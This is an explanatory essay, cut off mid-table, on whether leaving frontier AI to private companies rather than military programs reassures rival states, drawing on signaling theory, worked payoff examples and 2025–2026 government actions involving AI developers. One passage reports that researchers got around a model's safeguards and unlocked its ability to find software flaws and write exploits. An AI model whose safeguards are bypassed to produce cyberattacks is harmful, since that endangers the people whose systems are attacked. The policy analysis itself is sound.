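# Civilian or military control of frontier AI, and whether it reassures rival states

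## What does civilian control of frontier AI mean, and why would a rival care?

Private companies build most of the world's most capable artificial intelligence. The leading developers include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceX in the United States, and Alibaba and Moonshot in China. Both governments regulate these firms, buy from them and sometimes give them orders, but by mid-2026 neither had seized one. A state that worries about its rival's AI therefore has to decide how reassured to be that private companies build most of it.

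Civilian control of frontier AI seems to give a rival some reason for comfort. The argument is that a government bent on dominating others would gather the best researchers and the most chips into a secret program under military command, much as the United States did to build the atomic bomb. A government that leaves the work to companies selling chatbots to the public, and runs no secret program alongside them, would therefore show that it has no such aim. The counterargument is that governments can buy what companies build, or use the law to take it, so a rival learns almost nothing about a state's plans from knowing who employs the engineers.

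### Why a lead in AI could frighten a rival

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of building them. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) names Claude, ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini as examples and excludes the narrower AI techniques that security products have used for years. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that matches or exceeds people at most or all intellectual tasks. A single system that could keep a company's accounts, design its products and argue its lawsuits as well as the staff do would come close. Definitions of AGI differ. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers, the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe require only that AGI match people at most economically valuable work. Karl Mueller,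 another contributor, adds the ability to improve itself without human help, which leads enthusiasts to expect explosive growth and transformed armies soon afterwards.

Rivals fear that whoever develops advanced AI first will gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that its holder could impose its will on them and keep doing so. A country would have this advantage if its AI let it destroy all of an enemy's nuclear weapons in one strike and regain that ability whenever the enemy rearmed. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) mention "wonder weapons", devastating cyberattacks and expertly made influence operations as possible routes to such an advantage. In the worst case, which they call "trampling", the holder uses its lead to threaten another country's survival.

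A government that expects to fall this far behind has a reason to act early. If the gap will only widen, acting now looks better than acting later, even to leaders who would prefer to do neither. Preventive action is sabotage or attack meant to stop a rival before it becomes too strong; Israel's bombing of an unfinished Iraqi reactor in 1981 is a standard example. Against AI, Mueller lists data centers, chip factories, power supplies, the models themselves and the people who build them as possible targets, and the means range from missiles to hacking and assassination. Patell and Guest think that leaders who saw their state's survival at stake might act even at the risk of nuclear war.

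Experts disagree on whether AI could ever confer such a lead. James Fearon, a political scientist who also writes in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, thinks it very unlikely against a country with well-protected nuclear forces. A disarming strike against submarines, mobile launchers and decoys would need thousands of uncertain steps to work on the first attempt, with no realistic rehearsal. Even if the attacker had a perfect missile shield, the enemy could still smuggle bombs in or send them by sea. Fearon gives the example of North Korea, whose arsenal keeps it quite secure from invasion even though its economy is minuscule compared with those of its adversaries. Patell and Guest also consider it "not at all clear" that a decisive advantage is possible. They cite Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) among the works on the other side. On the likelihood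 of preventive conflict, they place Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang at the high end of the range and the RAND analyst Zachary Burdette and colleagues at the low end.

Fearon's argument is strong on the physics and logistics, but the danger remains because leaders act on what they believe. A government that wrongly thinks its deterrent is about to fail has the same motive to strike as one that is right. Mueller therefore focuses on beliefs, but allows that China's leaders may have no interest in striking, because they might prefer to let American firms go first, copy the results and put them to better use.

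A state can also frighten its neighbors without having aggressive plans. In a security dilemma, steps that one state takes for its own safety make another state less safe. For instance, an agency that trains a model to find flaws in its own country's software can also use it to find flaws in other countries' software. Reassurance means trying to convince a rival that one does not intend to threaten it, for example by opening a data center to foreign inspectors. Mueller mentions the more drastic option of deliberately leaving one's own AI infrastructure exposed, so that the rival can still punish bad behavior.

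Patell and Guest point out that a rival may be unsure of three things: whether a decisive advantage is possible, whether the United States is on course to get one, and whether it would use one to trample others. Civilian control, in the sense of leaving AI to companies, does nothing to settle the first. It might ease the third, as evidence of what the government wants, though an act is better evidence when a state with worse intentions would have had too much to lose by doing it. It might also make it harder for the government to use AI. Mueller notes that Chinese leaders could doubt Washington's ability to control and wield an AGI that belonged to a private American laboratory. A rival reassured by that doubt would not have to trust anyone's intentions, but would have to believe that a company could refuse its government, or at least slow it down.

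Patell and Guest put little weight on private ownership. The government can buy strategically important capabilities from firms that stay independent, and in 2025 the Pentagon made awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI with a ceiling of $200 million. These ties may grow closer, and a rival may assume close ties where few exist. When Google DeepMind's AlphaGo program reached superhuman strength at the board game Go, Chinese military researchers treated it as an extension of American state power, according to research that Patell and Guest quote. If Beijing did not see a company's game-playing program as civilian, the civilian label alone will not do much to reassure it about models that write working cyberattacks.

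### Who builds, who uses and who decides

"Civilian control" can refer to who builds the AI, who uses it or who decides on its use. Arguments about it often switch between these meanings, and the same case can look civilian under one and military under another.

A rival can identify the builder most easily but learns the least from knowing it. As Patell and Guest observe, defense contractors make many of the weapons that the US military buys. Rivals find a bomber no less threatening when a private company built it.

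For a general-purpose model, the user matters more, since the same software can summarize a sales report or an intelligence file. *The GPT Dilemma* (2024), a study of military uses of large general-purpose models, classifies a system as civilian or military by who uses it. By that test, much of American frontier AI is now both. In May 2026 the War Department, as the US Department of Defense now calls itself, announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle to put their AI on its classified networks for "lawful operational use". The companies build the systems and still sell to civilians, while soldiers use the systems to help with decisions in combat operations. The department also runs its own AI platform, GenAI.mil, which more than 1.3 million of its personnel had used within five months.

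Use also matters legally, because under Protocol I of the Geneva Conventions a civilian object becomes a lawful target if it makes an effective contribution to military action. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) warns that nobody has settled how this rule applies to models, training data and computing facilities that serve both civilians and armed forces. A data center full of commercial customers could therefore become a lawful target in wartime because of one military customer.

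Civilian control also depends on who decides how the AI may be used, which became a point of dispute in 2026. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, had put its model into classified government systems but ruled out its use for mass domestic surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon objected. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* (2026) describes the dispute as one over who sets the limits, since both sides agreed that the AI should serve the state. DefenseScoop's *DOD expands classified AI work with 8 companies excluding Anthropic* (2026) reports that the agreements with eight other companies came after that dispute and left Anthropic out. A private developer did refuse its government, as the hopeful reading of civilian control requires, but the refusal covered only that company's models, and the military found other suppliers.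 A rival could count on private firms to keep frontier AI out of a given military use only if all the leading developers refused together or a law bound them.

Weeks later the state overrode a developer on a matter unrelated to military customers. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a license before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models, including the company's foreign employees in the United States. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, traces the order to reports that researchers had found a way around the models' safeguards and unlocked their ability to find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone. The department restored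 access for selected partners on June 26 and, according to Digital Policy Alert's *United States government adopted export control directive to suspend access*, ended the order on June 30.

In that case a private company built the models and its customers were largely civilian, yet for eighteen days a government department decided who could use them. Mayer Brown's lawyers doubt that existing rules allow this, because the department had long held that remote access to software does not count as an export. A customer has sued. Bloomberg's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) also calls this use of export law unprecedented. A rival could read the episode in more than one way. Washington withheld a dangerous capability and did not requisition it for the armed forces. But the order took effect at once and the company complied, which suggests that private ownership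 might not slow the state down in a crisis. The government can also restrict access without a formal order. Later that month, Mayer Brown adds, another developer limited the first release of its new models to a small group of partners because the government had asked.

### A scale of state involvement

Many arrangements fall between a chatbot company and a secret weapons laboratory. The six steps below run from least to most state involvement.

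| Step | What happens | Example or nearest case |
|---|---|---|
| Purely commercial work | Companies build models and sell them to the public; the state at most regulates | A consumer chatbot |
| Defense customers | Armed forces buy the companies' products or pay for trial projects | The 2025 Pentagon awards to four developers |
| Models adapted for classified networks | Companies fit their models to secret military systems | The May 2026 agreements with eight companies |
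| State direction of private companies | The government determines who may use a model, or when a company may release it | The June 2026 order to Anthropic |
| Nationalized civilian program | The state owns or directs the development, for civilian purposes | The Genesis Mission, in part |
| Classified military program | The state develops AI in secret for its armed forces | None known; the Manhattan Project is the model |

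The order is rough, because a government can direct a company that has no military customers, and a company with many of them can still decide its own releases. The Cairo Review predicts that Washington will follow a slightly different sequence, starting with reporting requirements and model testing, then setting conditions on training and release, then moving to classified development and dependence on defense contracts. Seizure would come only if all of that fails or a crisis strikes. Cheng and Katzke's *Soft Nationalization* (2024) divides the middle of the scale into thirteen groups of policy levers. The mildest include one-off contracts and disclosure rules. Stronger ones include government seats on company boards and "golden shares", which give the state a veto over major decisions without majority ownership. At the far end, the state buys the whole firm, as the US government did with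 the railroad company Conrail in 1976.

Ownership is a poor guide to where a country stands on this scale. In the discussion below *Soft Nationalization*, a co-author remarks that owning frontier AI is not the same as controlling it, and that a government might control the security uses of AI while owning little or none of the companies. According to the Cairo Review, Beijing steers private developers through registration rules, state purchasing, party channels and the allocation of computing power, and could make a company work as a national asset "without changing the nameplate on the door". Americans have begun to discuss partial ownership as well. The R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) calls equity stakes "soft" nationalization and outright ownership "hard", and opposes both. A rival that treats a formal takeover as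 its warning sign could miss most of the changes that ought to worry it.

The fifth step is the hardest to illustrate. The Genesis Mission is a state program run by a civilian department, the US Department of Energy, but it applies AI to scientific research and does not try to take over the building of frontier models. It had 297 projects in its first year, according to *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). Private developers and chipmakers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, are supplying $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits, as Wilkinson reported in *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (2026).

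Even this program is not entirely civilian. The department's July announcement, *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026), lists national security as an aim alongside energy and discovery science. Los Alamos and Sandia, two laboratories best known for nuclear weapons work, lead 13 of the projects. *Los Alamos, Sandia to work on AI projects for Trump's Genesis Mission* (Horwath, 2026) mentions fairly peaceful subjects (fusion energy, nuclear fuel and critical minerals), but a suspicious reader in Beijing would probably notice the laboratories' involvement first.

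In the arrangements furthest from civilian control, secrecy matters as much as military command. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) recounts how the US government paid for the Manhattan Project partly through a trust account that it hid from the Cabinet, the vice president and Congress. The same paper describes a state-run equivalent for AI as very unlikely. A government could come close to such a project without seizing any company. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) describes how it might gather all AGI development into a single project under its direct control while the firms remained formally private.

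Secrecy also weakens the claim that civilian control reassures rivals. A rival can see that companies do the work, but not whether a hidden program also exists. To confirm that none does, Patell and Guest suggest, outsiders might have to track large amounts of computing power across the United States and rule out secret data centers, a level of intrusion no nuclear-armed state has yet accepted for its AI.

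## When does restraint convince a rival?

Even if Chinese inspectors could visit every American data center and confirm that no secret program existed, Beijing would still have to guess whether Washington meant to leave AI with the companies, and what it would do with a decisive advantage. Patell and Guest define restraint as a decision not to threaten a rival's existence even when one's AI would make that easy. Leaving AI in civilian hands might be a sign of restraint, or it might just be the cheapest way to build the technology.

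Political scientists analyze this problem with signaling theory, which they adapted from economics. Cheap talk is a statement that requires no sacrifice, such as a private assurance from one president to another. An aggressive government can give the same assurance as a peaceful one, so the listener learns little from it. A costly signal is an act that informs others about a state's intentions because a state with different intentions would find the sacrifice too great.

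Patell and Guest still see some use in diplomacy. If American officials stress the same peaceful aims for years, a rival may come to believe them a little more, and regular meetings help show whether those aims are changing. But they treat talk as a supplement to acts that require giving something up.

A signal of restraint is credible when sending it would harm a dishonest sender. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, points out that it need not harm an honest one. A job applicant with a clean record loses nothing by agreeing to a background check, but a convicted embezzler would apply elsewhere to avoid it. Whether civilian control reassures rivals therefore depends on how much it would set back a government that secretly wanted to dominate others.

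### Four kinds of cost

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) describes two ways leaders can back up their words. They can tie their hands by arranging to be worse off later if they break their word. For example, a president might promise on television never to seize an AI company, knowing that doing so would then lose votes. Leaders can also sink costs, which means taking a loss now that they bear whatever happens later. The usual example is mobilizing troops, although mobilization also ties hands to some extent.

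In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, Quek (2020) identified two more kinds based on when the state pays and whether its later conduct can change the cost. Installment costs come due in the future whatever the state does, like the upkeep of a nuclear base on an ally's territory. Reducible costs are paid up front, but the state can recover some of them by doing what it said it would. Bomb shelters, one of Quek's examples, are expensive to build, and the state recovers some of that cost only if it goes to war as it threatened. Patell and Guest reverse the example for restraint, so that the state recovers its costs by not attacking.

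| Kind of cost | When the state pays | Effect of its later conduct | Nearest equivalent in civilian control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | It pays only if it breaks its word | A public promise not to take over AI companies |
| Sunk | Now | None | Military capability already given up by not running a state program |
| Installment | Later | None | The yearly burden of relying on companies that can refuse |
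| Reducible | Now | It recovers the cost by keeping its word | Almost none; a deposit that the state would forfeit by seizing a company |

Quek also tested the four kinds of cost on 1,707 American adults in December 2017. They read that country X had threatened country Z with war over territory, and that the threat had cost X either 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale. Then they rated how likely X was to carry it out. All four kinds of cost made the threat more believable at 10, but only reducible costs did so at 2. The experiments tested threats, not assurances, so they give only a hint about reassurance. They suggest that civilian control, which involves almost no reducible costs, may not reassure rivals unless its costs are high.

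*Decoding Intentions* (2023), by Imbrie, Daniels and Toner of CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, applies the four kinds to AI. Its examples include public commitments to test models (tying hands), licensing rules and large testing facilities (sunk costs), tools for tracking the chips in data centers (installment costs), and investment in interpretable models (reducible costs). Several of these would reveal little about whether a government wishes to dominate, because even one with the most aggressive plans would want models it could test and understand. Patell and Guest raise a similar doubt about research on making models follow written rules, which developers and governments want anyway.

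Civilian control, where companies build the AI and decide how others may use it, imposes mostly installment costs on the government. Each year the government accepts that its suppliers can refuse it, and lets them sell capabilities worldwide that it might have kept for itself. Quek distinguishes installment costs that a state cannot escape from those it might stop bearing. Civilian control imposes the second kind, because a government can end it. A rival therefore has to estimate how many of the future costs the government will actually bear, and Quek concludes that such a signal may need the support of tied hands, which for AI means some penalty for taking over the companies or their models.

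Voters may not punish a leader for breaking a promise of restraint. Patell and Guest doubt that Americans would if the promise was made to a foreign adversary, particularly if the United States benefited from breaking it. Yoder cites experiments in which the public punished leaders less for abandoning assurances than for abandoning threats, or not at all. But Patell and Guest also cite a survey experiment which found that the prospect of public punishment can make assurances credible. Allies could also punish a broken promise, but Yoder notes that they would need to disapprove of the reversal and have other partners available. An ally that shares Washington's fear of China might welcome the reversal.

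Markets are another possible source of a penalty. *Costly Adjustments, Markets and International Reassurance*, an article in the *British Journal of Political Science*, models leaders whose promises to cooperate lead competing firms to make expensive adjustments. If the adjustments cost enough, a cooperative leader can reveal true preferences just by announcing them. AI companies have invested heavily in selling to the public and to foreign customers, and a government that militarized the companies would put those investments at risk. This would give commercial developers an advantage over a civilian ministry in reassuring rivals. However, most of that investment is a bet on demand for AI, not on peace with China, and a government that expected to dominate the world might accept the investors' losses.

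### Why honest states pay too

A threat is easier to make believable than a promise of good behavior. A state that publicly vows to defend an island loses nothing if it already intends to fight, and the ships it buys to back up the vow will be useful in the fight. Yoder finds that reassurance usually requires more sacrifice. The usual methods are cutting one's forces, passing up easy conquests, accepting lopsided arms control or buying defensive weapons even where offensive ones work better. All of them can leave a peaceful state more exposed, both to the rival and to everyone else.

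The same would be true of AI. If the United States kept frontier models out of its armed forces to reassure China, it would also have weaker forces against Russia and North Korea, which had promised nothing in return. A government with no wish to dominate anyone could reasonably refuse for that reason.

This reluctance makes aggressive states harder to identify. When honest states will send only weak signals, dishonest states can easily copy them. Peaceful states can also look uncooperative simply because they are saving money. In Yoder's example, Britain in the late 19th century was trying to work out whether a rising and protectionist United States shared its preference for open trade. The Americans had little reason to help pay for an open trading order while Britain was already maintaining it.

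Rivals often cannot tell why a state acted, either. China's push into the South China Sea could be about natural resources, national identity, trade routes or the regional military balance, and Yoder notes that the United States cares much more about some of these than others. An American government might leave AI to companies out of restraint, out of belief in free markets, or because it could not match the salaries they pay. Hostile governments have a strong reason to offer the harmless explanation, as Nazi Germany did when it presented its early expansion as the reunification of ethnic Germans. A state that took over its AI laboratories would probably say it was protecting them from spies, whether or not that was the reason.

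### When an aggressive state will pretend

A numerical example shows how far civilian control would have to reduce an aggressive state's chance of domination to convince a rival. Suppose the aggressive state values safe development of AI, free from attack by its rival, at 10 and domination at 50. It could make an open military dash for advanced AI, which is worth 25 after accounting for the risk that the rival tries to stop it. Or it could imitate a restrained state and leave AI in civilian hands, which lowers its payoff by 5 and cuts its chance of domination by a fraction *q*, from 0 (no reduction) to 1 (no chance left).

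Imitation gives the aggressive state 10 for safe development and 50(1 − *q*) for what remains of its chance to dominate, minus the cost of 5:

10 + 50(1 − *q*) − 5 = 55 − 50*q*

The state stops pretending when the dash has the higher payoff, which happens when 55 − 50*q* is less than 25, or when *q* is greater than 0.6. Civilian control therefore has to remove more than 60% of the chance of domination before an aggressive state will abandon it and reveal that it is aggressive.

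If the government can reverse civilian control overnight, the state loses only a day by starting with it, and *q* is near zero. Pretending then yields 55, more than twice as much as the dash, and any aggressive state would do it. Anthropic's immediate compliance with the Commerce Department's order in June 2026 suggests that private ownership alone gives a low *q*. The fraction would be higher if military use required separate models, staff and data centers that took years to assemble. To be convinced, the rival would also have to see that *q* was high, which depends on how easily an outsider can tell civilian from military AI.

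Raising the cost of civilian control works less well than making it binding. If *q* stayed at zero and the cost rose, the aggressive state would keep pretending until the cost passed 35, because it has so much to gain. A restrained state, which wants only the 10 from safe development, would lose more than it gained once the cost passed 10.

Patell and Guest reach the same result with a formal model. One state knows whether it would exploit a decisive advantage, but its rival does not, and the rival must decide whether to attack before that state gains the advantage. Neither sunk nor installment costs can show the rival which kind of state it faces, because an aggressive state has more to gain from avoiding an early war and will accept costs at least as high to do so. They contrast this with Fearon's model, in which costs do help to distinguish resolved states from bluffers, because a state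 that bluffs in an ordinary crisis may have to fight a dangerous war. The holder of a decisive advantage could break its word at almost no risk.

Tied hands can succeed in their model only if the penalty for exploiting the advantage is at least as large as the gain. An aggressive state will then make the promise too, and keep it. The rival never finds out which kind of state it was dealing with, but it doesn't need to. The same holds for civilian control with a very high *q*. If *q* were 0.9, even a state that was only pretending would have a tenth of its original chance to dominate.

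At *q* = 1, civilian control would be what Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee, an action that makes it impossible to trample rivals later. They doubt that anyone could provide one soon. AI with no skill at designing weapons might still speed up the research that leads to them, and might help build a successor without the same limits. Controls strict enough to prevent this could also stop AI from contributing to much useful science.

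The result also depends on how badly an open dash would go. If the rival were certain to attack, the dash would be worth nothing, and the aggressive state would pretend at any value of *q*, because it would still get 5 even at *q* = 1. Harsh punishment for open aggression thus encourages aggressive states to hide their intentions. Yoder mentions limited containment as a possible remedy. A rising state gains less by pretending if it will meet some opposition however it behaves, but peaceful states would face the same opposition.

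### How much the rival learns

In reality, a rival cannot expect all aggressive states to behave one way and all restrained states another. Suppose it initially thinks there is a 40% chance that the other state is aggressive, and believes that 90% of restrained states and 70% of aggressive states would leave AI in civilian hands. Of 100 such states, 60 would be restrained and 40 aggressive, and they would divide as follows.

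| What the state does | Restrained states | Aggressive states | Chance that it is aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays civilian | 54 | 28 | 28 out of 82, or about 34% |
| Leaves civilian control | 6 | 12 | 12 out of 18, or about 67% |

The rival's estimate of the chance that the state is aggressive falls by only six percentage points if the state keeps AI under civilian control, but rises by 27 if it abandons civilian control. Most states keep civilian control whether or not they are aggressive, so this is roughly what the rival expected to see. Few states abandon it, and most of those that do are aggressive. On these numbers, a government gains little trust by keeping AI civilian and could lose a lot by stopping.

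The asymmetry depends on the assumption that restrained states seldom leave and that aggressive states are three times as likely to leave. A peaceful government might nationalize AI for other reasons, such as preventing theft or accidents. If 25% of restrained states left instead of 10%, a departure would raise the rival's estimate of the chance that the state is aggressive to only about 44%. If both kinds left equally often, the rival would learn nothing from either choice.

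How much a fall of six points matters depends on how close the rival is to acting. In Patell and Guest's model, a rival holds back from preventive war as long as the probability of being trampled is no greater than *c*/*V*, where *c* is its loss from the war and *V* is its loss from being trampled. If being trampled was twice as bad as the war, the rival would hold back at any probability up to 50%. A fall from 40% to 34% would then change nothing, while a rise to 67% could start a war. With a threshold of 37%, the same fall would be enough to prevent one. The threshold is higher when war would be more damaging to the rival, so a rival that expected a nuclear response would tolerate a greater risk of being trampled.

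### Growing power and changing leaders

In these examples, the state's power and intentions stay fixed. Patell and Guest identify two ways advanced AI could change them and make today's signals misleading.

In the power shift problem, AI makes a state so much stronger or richer that costs that look large today become trivial. In the worked example, a cost of 5 is a tenth of the value of domination, but if AI raised that value to 500, the cost would be a hundredth of it. If an open dash were still worth 25, because the rival would fight harder to stop it, civilian control would have to remove 96% of the chance of domination to expose an aggressive state. If the dash also became ten times as valuable, 51% would be enough. Reputation could matter less too. States keep promises partly because they will have to deal with one another again, and a country with a decisive advantage might no longer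 care about that.

A rising state may also behave well only because it is still weak. Yoder gives the example of China in the early 2000s, which was mostly cooperative. American observers knew that even a hostile China would have cooperated at that point, to avoid containment while its economy grew, so the United States hedged against it. Chinese leaders could apply the same reasoning to American AI. Washington now leaves AI to companies while rivals can still retaliate, which is weak evidence of what it would do once they no longer could.

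The type shift problem is that intentions can change. Elections bring in new leaders, and existing leaders may become more ambitious as domination comes within reach. Suppose the rival sees AI stay civilian and lowers its estimate that the government is aggressive from 40% to 34%, but thinks one in ten restrained governments will turn aggressive before the technology matures. Its estimate for when the technology matures is then about 41%, slightly higher than where it started. A president's promise is especially weak protection against this, because it may have to bind a successor who never made it.

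Patell and Guest reply that a partly uncertain rival needs less reassurance. Suppose it thinks there is a 50% chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 50% chance that the United States would get one if so, and a 41% chance that the United States would then use it to trample others. Multiplying these gives a risk of about 10%, well below both thresholds above. The rival may also expect to catch up eventually, in which case restraint would only have to last until then. Patell and Guest accept that their measures would probably fail against a rival that was confident that the United States would gain such an advantage and want to abuse it.

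This reply is convincing while nobody knows how far AI will go. But most of its reassurance comes from that uncertainty, which may shrink if AI keeps advancing. A rival would then need the strongest evidence of American intentions when the sacrifices behind that evidence had become easiest to bear.

### Can great powers read each other's intentions?

Sebastian Rosato, a political scientist at the University of Notre Dame, thinks that signals of this kind cannot settle what a rival intends. In the Belfer Center's *Why the United States and China Are on a Collision Course* (2015), he argues that great powers cannot be confident about one another's plans. Even in a democracy, only a handful of people know those plans, and they have good reasons to hide them, since a peaceful state may want to look fierce and an aggressive one may want to look harmless.

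Rosato also rejects the indirect evidence on which civilian control would have to rely. He considers domestic institutions a poor guide to intentions because leaders can use their authority and access to information to get the policies they want. Shared ideology did not keep the peace in the First World War, when Germany fought four other liberal powers. Military restraint is rare because it leaves a state vulnerable, and at the World Disarmament Conference of 1932 governments could not agree on which weapons were defensive. Future intentions are even harder to know because leaders and circumstances change. In a later book, *Intentions in Great Power Politics* (2021), Rosato argues that the United States and the Soviet Union still mistrusted each other at the end of the Cold War, a standard example of successful reassurance.

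Andrew Kydd, a political scientist who studies trust between states, gives a more hopeful answer. His *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000) shows that costly signals can reassure when trustworthy states are willing to take more risks for mutual cooperation than untrustworthy ones. The signal must be risky enough to deter a state that plans to cheat, but not so risky that an honest state won't send it. Glaser, Kydd and colleagues also replied directly to Rosato in *Correspondence* (2015).

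In *Signaling under the Security Dilemma*, Yoder and Haynes (2020) tested Kydd's model in laboratory experiments and found strong support for the direction of the effects it predicts. This counts against the idea that people always assume the worst, although the participants' decisions did not put a country at risk. In a more recent article, Yoder argues that reassurance is harder than its supporters have assumed, especially when power is shifting, but still possible under some conditions.

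Part of the disagreement is about how much certainty a state needs. Rosato shows that a great power can rarely be confident of another's peaceful intentions, but a rival deciding whether to launch a preventive war does not need confidence. It only has to think the danger is smaller than the harm of fighting, and modest evidence can sometimes be enough to persuade it.

Kydd's condition is harder to meet for AI. In ordinary politics, a trustworthy state may well risk more for cooperation than an aggressive one, because it values cooperation for its own sake. In Patell and Guest's model, the reverse is true when a decisive advantage is within reach. The aggressive state gains more from keeping the peace until its AI is ready, so it will sacrifice more to look trustworthy. By Kydd's standard, civilian control could then reassure a rival only if it actually made domination harder.

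## Can a rival tell civilian AI from military AI?

Civilian control can reassure a rival only if the rival can see it. A Chinese satellite can photograph an American data center and measure its heat, but it can't show whether people are using the chips inside to draft sales emails or plan an air campaign. If civilian and military AI look the same from outside, a government that keeps its AI entirely civilian will struggle to distinguish itself from one that falsely claims to.

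### Detection and disclosure

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, the political scientists whose definition of AGI appears above, published a theory in 2023 of why states manage to limit some weapons and not others. They think two properties of a technology, distinguishability and integration, explain the difference. Dual use alone can't explain it, because nearly all military technologies have civilian counterparts. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell a technology's civilian uses from its military ones. It depends on what the technology looks like, how states develop and deploy it, and how fast they could convert it from one use to the other. Integration is how deeply the technology is embedded in both the civilian economy and the armed forces.

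A rival has to inspect more closely to catch cheating when military and civilian uses of a technology are hard to tell apart, and close inspection reveals more secrets when the technology is used throughout the military and the civilian economy. Inspectors at a uranium plant learn about little besides uranium. Inspectors at a commercial drone factory might also learn how many military drones the country could build in a war, which buildings to bomb first, and trade secrets such as how the company makes its batteries.

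| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian and military versions look different | Long-range missiles from about 1970: treaties, at first without inspectors | Warships: the naval treaties of 1922 and 1930, which each side checked with its own spies |
| Civilian and military versions look alike | Nuclear fuel production: a treaty with intrusive inspections | Drones, cyber weapons and, from about 1970, satellites: no new limits |

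Vaynman and Volpe tested the theory on 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or to carry weapons. Some changed category over time, which makes 29 cases. Five of these combined low distinguishability with high integration, which they call the "dead zone". States reached an agreement on only one of the five, biotechnology, and had no good way to verify it.

Long-range missiles became easier to tell apart from space rockets when states began to deploy them differently. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a missile freeze, largely because the Soviet space program used the same boosters and launch sites as the missile force. Washington wanted inspectors at both, and Moscow refused. By the early 1970s the missiles were in hardened silos, while the space rockets had grown larger and still flew from well-known launch sites. American intelligence could tell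 them apart, so Washington stopped asking for inspections.

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the dead zone, because any sign of military use would be buried in code, and showing that code to inspectors could expose other weapons and commercial products that rely on it. Their theory is about treaties, but the same trade-off applies to a government acting alone. To prove that its armed forces were not using a company's model, it would have to open its military networks to foreigners.

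Vaynman and Volpe's cases support this prediction only indirectly. The two left out technologies that merely improve other weapons, such as electricity and microprocessors, and AI has at least as much in common with these as with a battleship. Most of the omitted technologies are widely used, and their military uses are hard to tell from civilian ones. No treaty limits them, but Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge that states had little reason to want limits.

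Volpe's earlier work on 3D printing suggests that a new technology can make civilian and military uses easier or harder to tell apart. A factory that prints nuclear components reveals less than one full of specialized molds, and engineers can email the designs abroad. In one scenario Volpe discusses, an inspector at a reactor fuel company finds a design file for a plutonium sphere, and the company says it belongs to an experiment. But printers can record everything they make, and suppliers already collect some of this data for business reasons, so digital manufacturing could make peaceful use easier to verify. Data centers keep records too, but a rival would need a way to check that nobody had altered them.

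### What an outsider can see at each stage

Alan Hickey of OpenAI applied the theory to general-purpose models in *The GPT Dilemma*, from training inputs to the deployed system.

Before a model exists, a rival can see mainly chips and buildings. The largest training runs use so much power and water that satellites and other sensors might detect them. In 2024, a single company, ASML, made the machines that print the most advanced chips, so the machines' buyers are fairly easy to trace. Hickey still rates the distinguishability of computing power as low to medium, because chips that model the climate can also run military simulations. Data is harder to distinguish, since developers first train a model on text too general to reveal a purpose. The smaller datasets used for fine-tuning, which adapts a trained model to a particular job, would reveal more. Satellite pictures of missile launchers,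 for example, would suggest a military use, but a rival is unlikely to get hold of such a dataset. Algorithms are the hardest to classify, and developers guard the details closely.

A finished model is easier to examine if its developer sells it. Anyone with access can test how well a commercial model writes cyberattacks, whereas no foreign government can test an American missile this way. The results show the minimum capability the state could have. A rival can learn little from them about the state's plans, and will learn less as models become more general, because a model that helps doctors make diagnoses could also help medics sort casualties on a battlefield. Armed forces also test their own versions in secret. Measures that keep a model away from a rival also prevent the rival from checking it. Anthropic, for example, says it gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue to cut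 off companies linked to the Chinese Communist Party.

The best evidence that a model has a military use appears when someone connects it to a weapon. Hickey gives the example of Aegis, an American missile defense system that works against short- and medium-range missiles but not the longest-range ones. In 2009 Vladimir Putin supported its deployment because it posed little threat to Russia's missiles. A general-purpose model might learn to track missiles of any range, which would remove part of that reassurance, but the interceptors still couldn't stop the longest-range ones. Hickey therefore rates distinguishability as high for hardware and medium for software, and considers limits on weapons more practical than limits on models.

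Hickey proposes a conversion rate for deployment. If a 10% improvement in civilian models leads to a 9% improvement in military capability, the rate is 0.9. When the rate is close to 1, a rival can hardly separate civilian progress from military progress. In 2024 Hickey judged the rate to be low, partly because armed forces had barely adopted these models and did not find them reliable enough. That reason is out of date, because the American military now uses the models widely. Hickey's other reason is still more convincing. Frontier developers earn most of their money from civilians and design their products for them, whereas the early chipmaker Fairchild Semiconductor got up to 95% of its revenue from the military and NASA.

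### One model on two networks

Anthropic's Claude shows how little may change when a public model goes into secret work. Government customers could at first use the ordinary Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku through Amazon's hosting service, according to Washington Technology's *Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus* (2025). In June 2025 the company announced versions that only people working in classified environments can use. According to Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers*, these versions refuse less when they handle classified information, understand intelligence and defense documents better, and are stronger in languages that matter to national security. By 2026, Anthropic was listing intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations among the government's uses of Claude.

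| Feature | Change from the public to the classified version | What a rival can see |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts | National security agencies become customers | Whatever the company or the government announces |
| Staff | Some employees need security clearances | Job advertisements |
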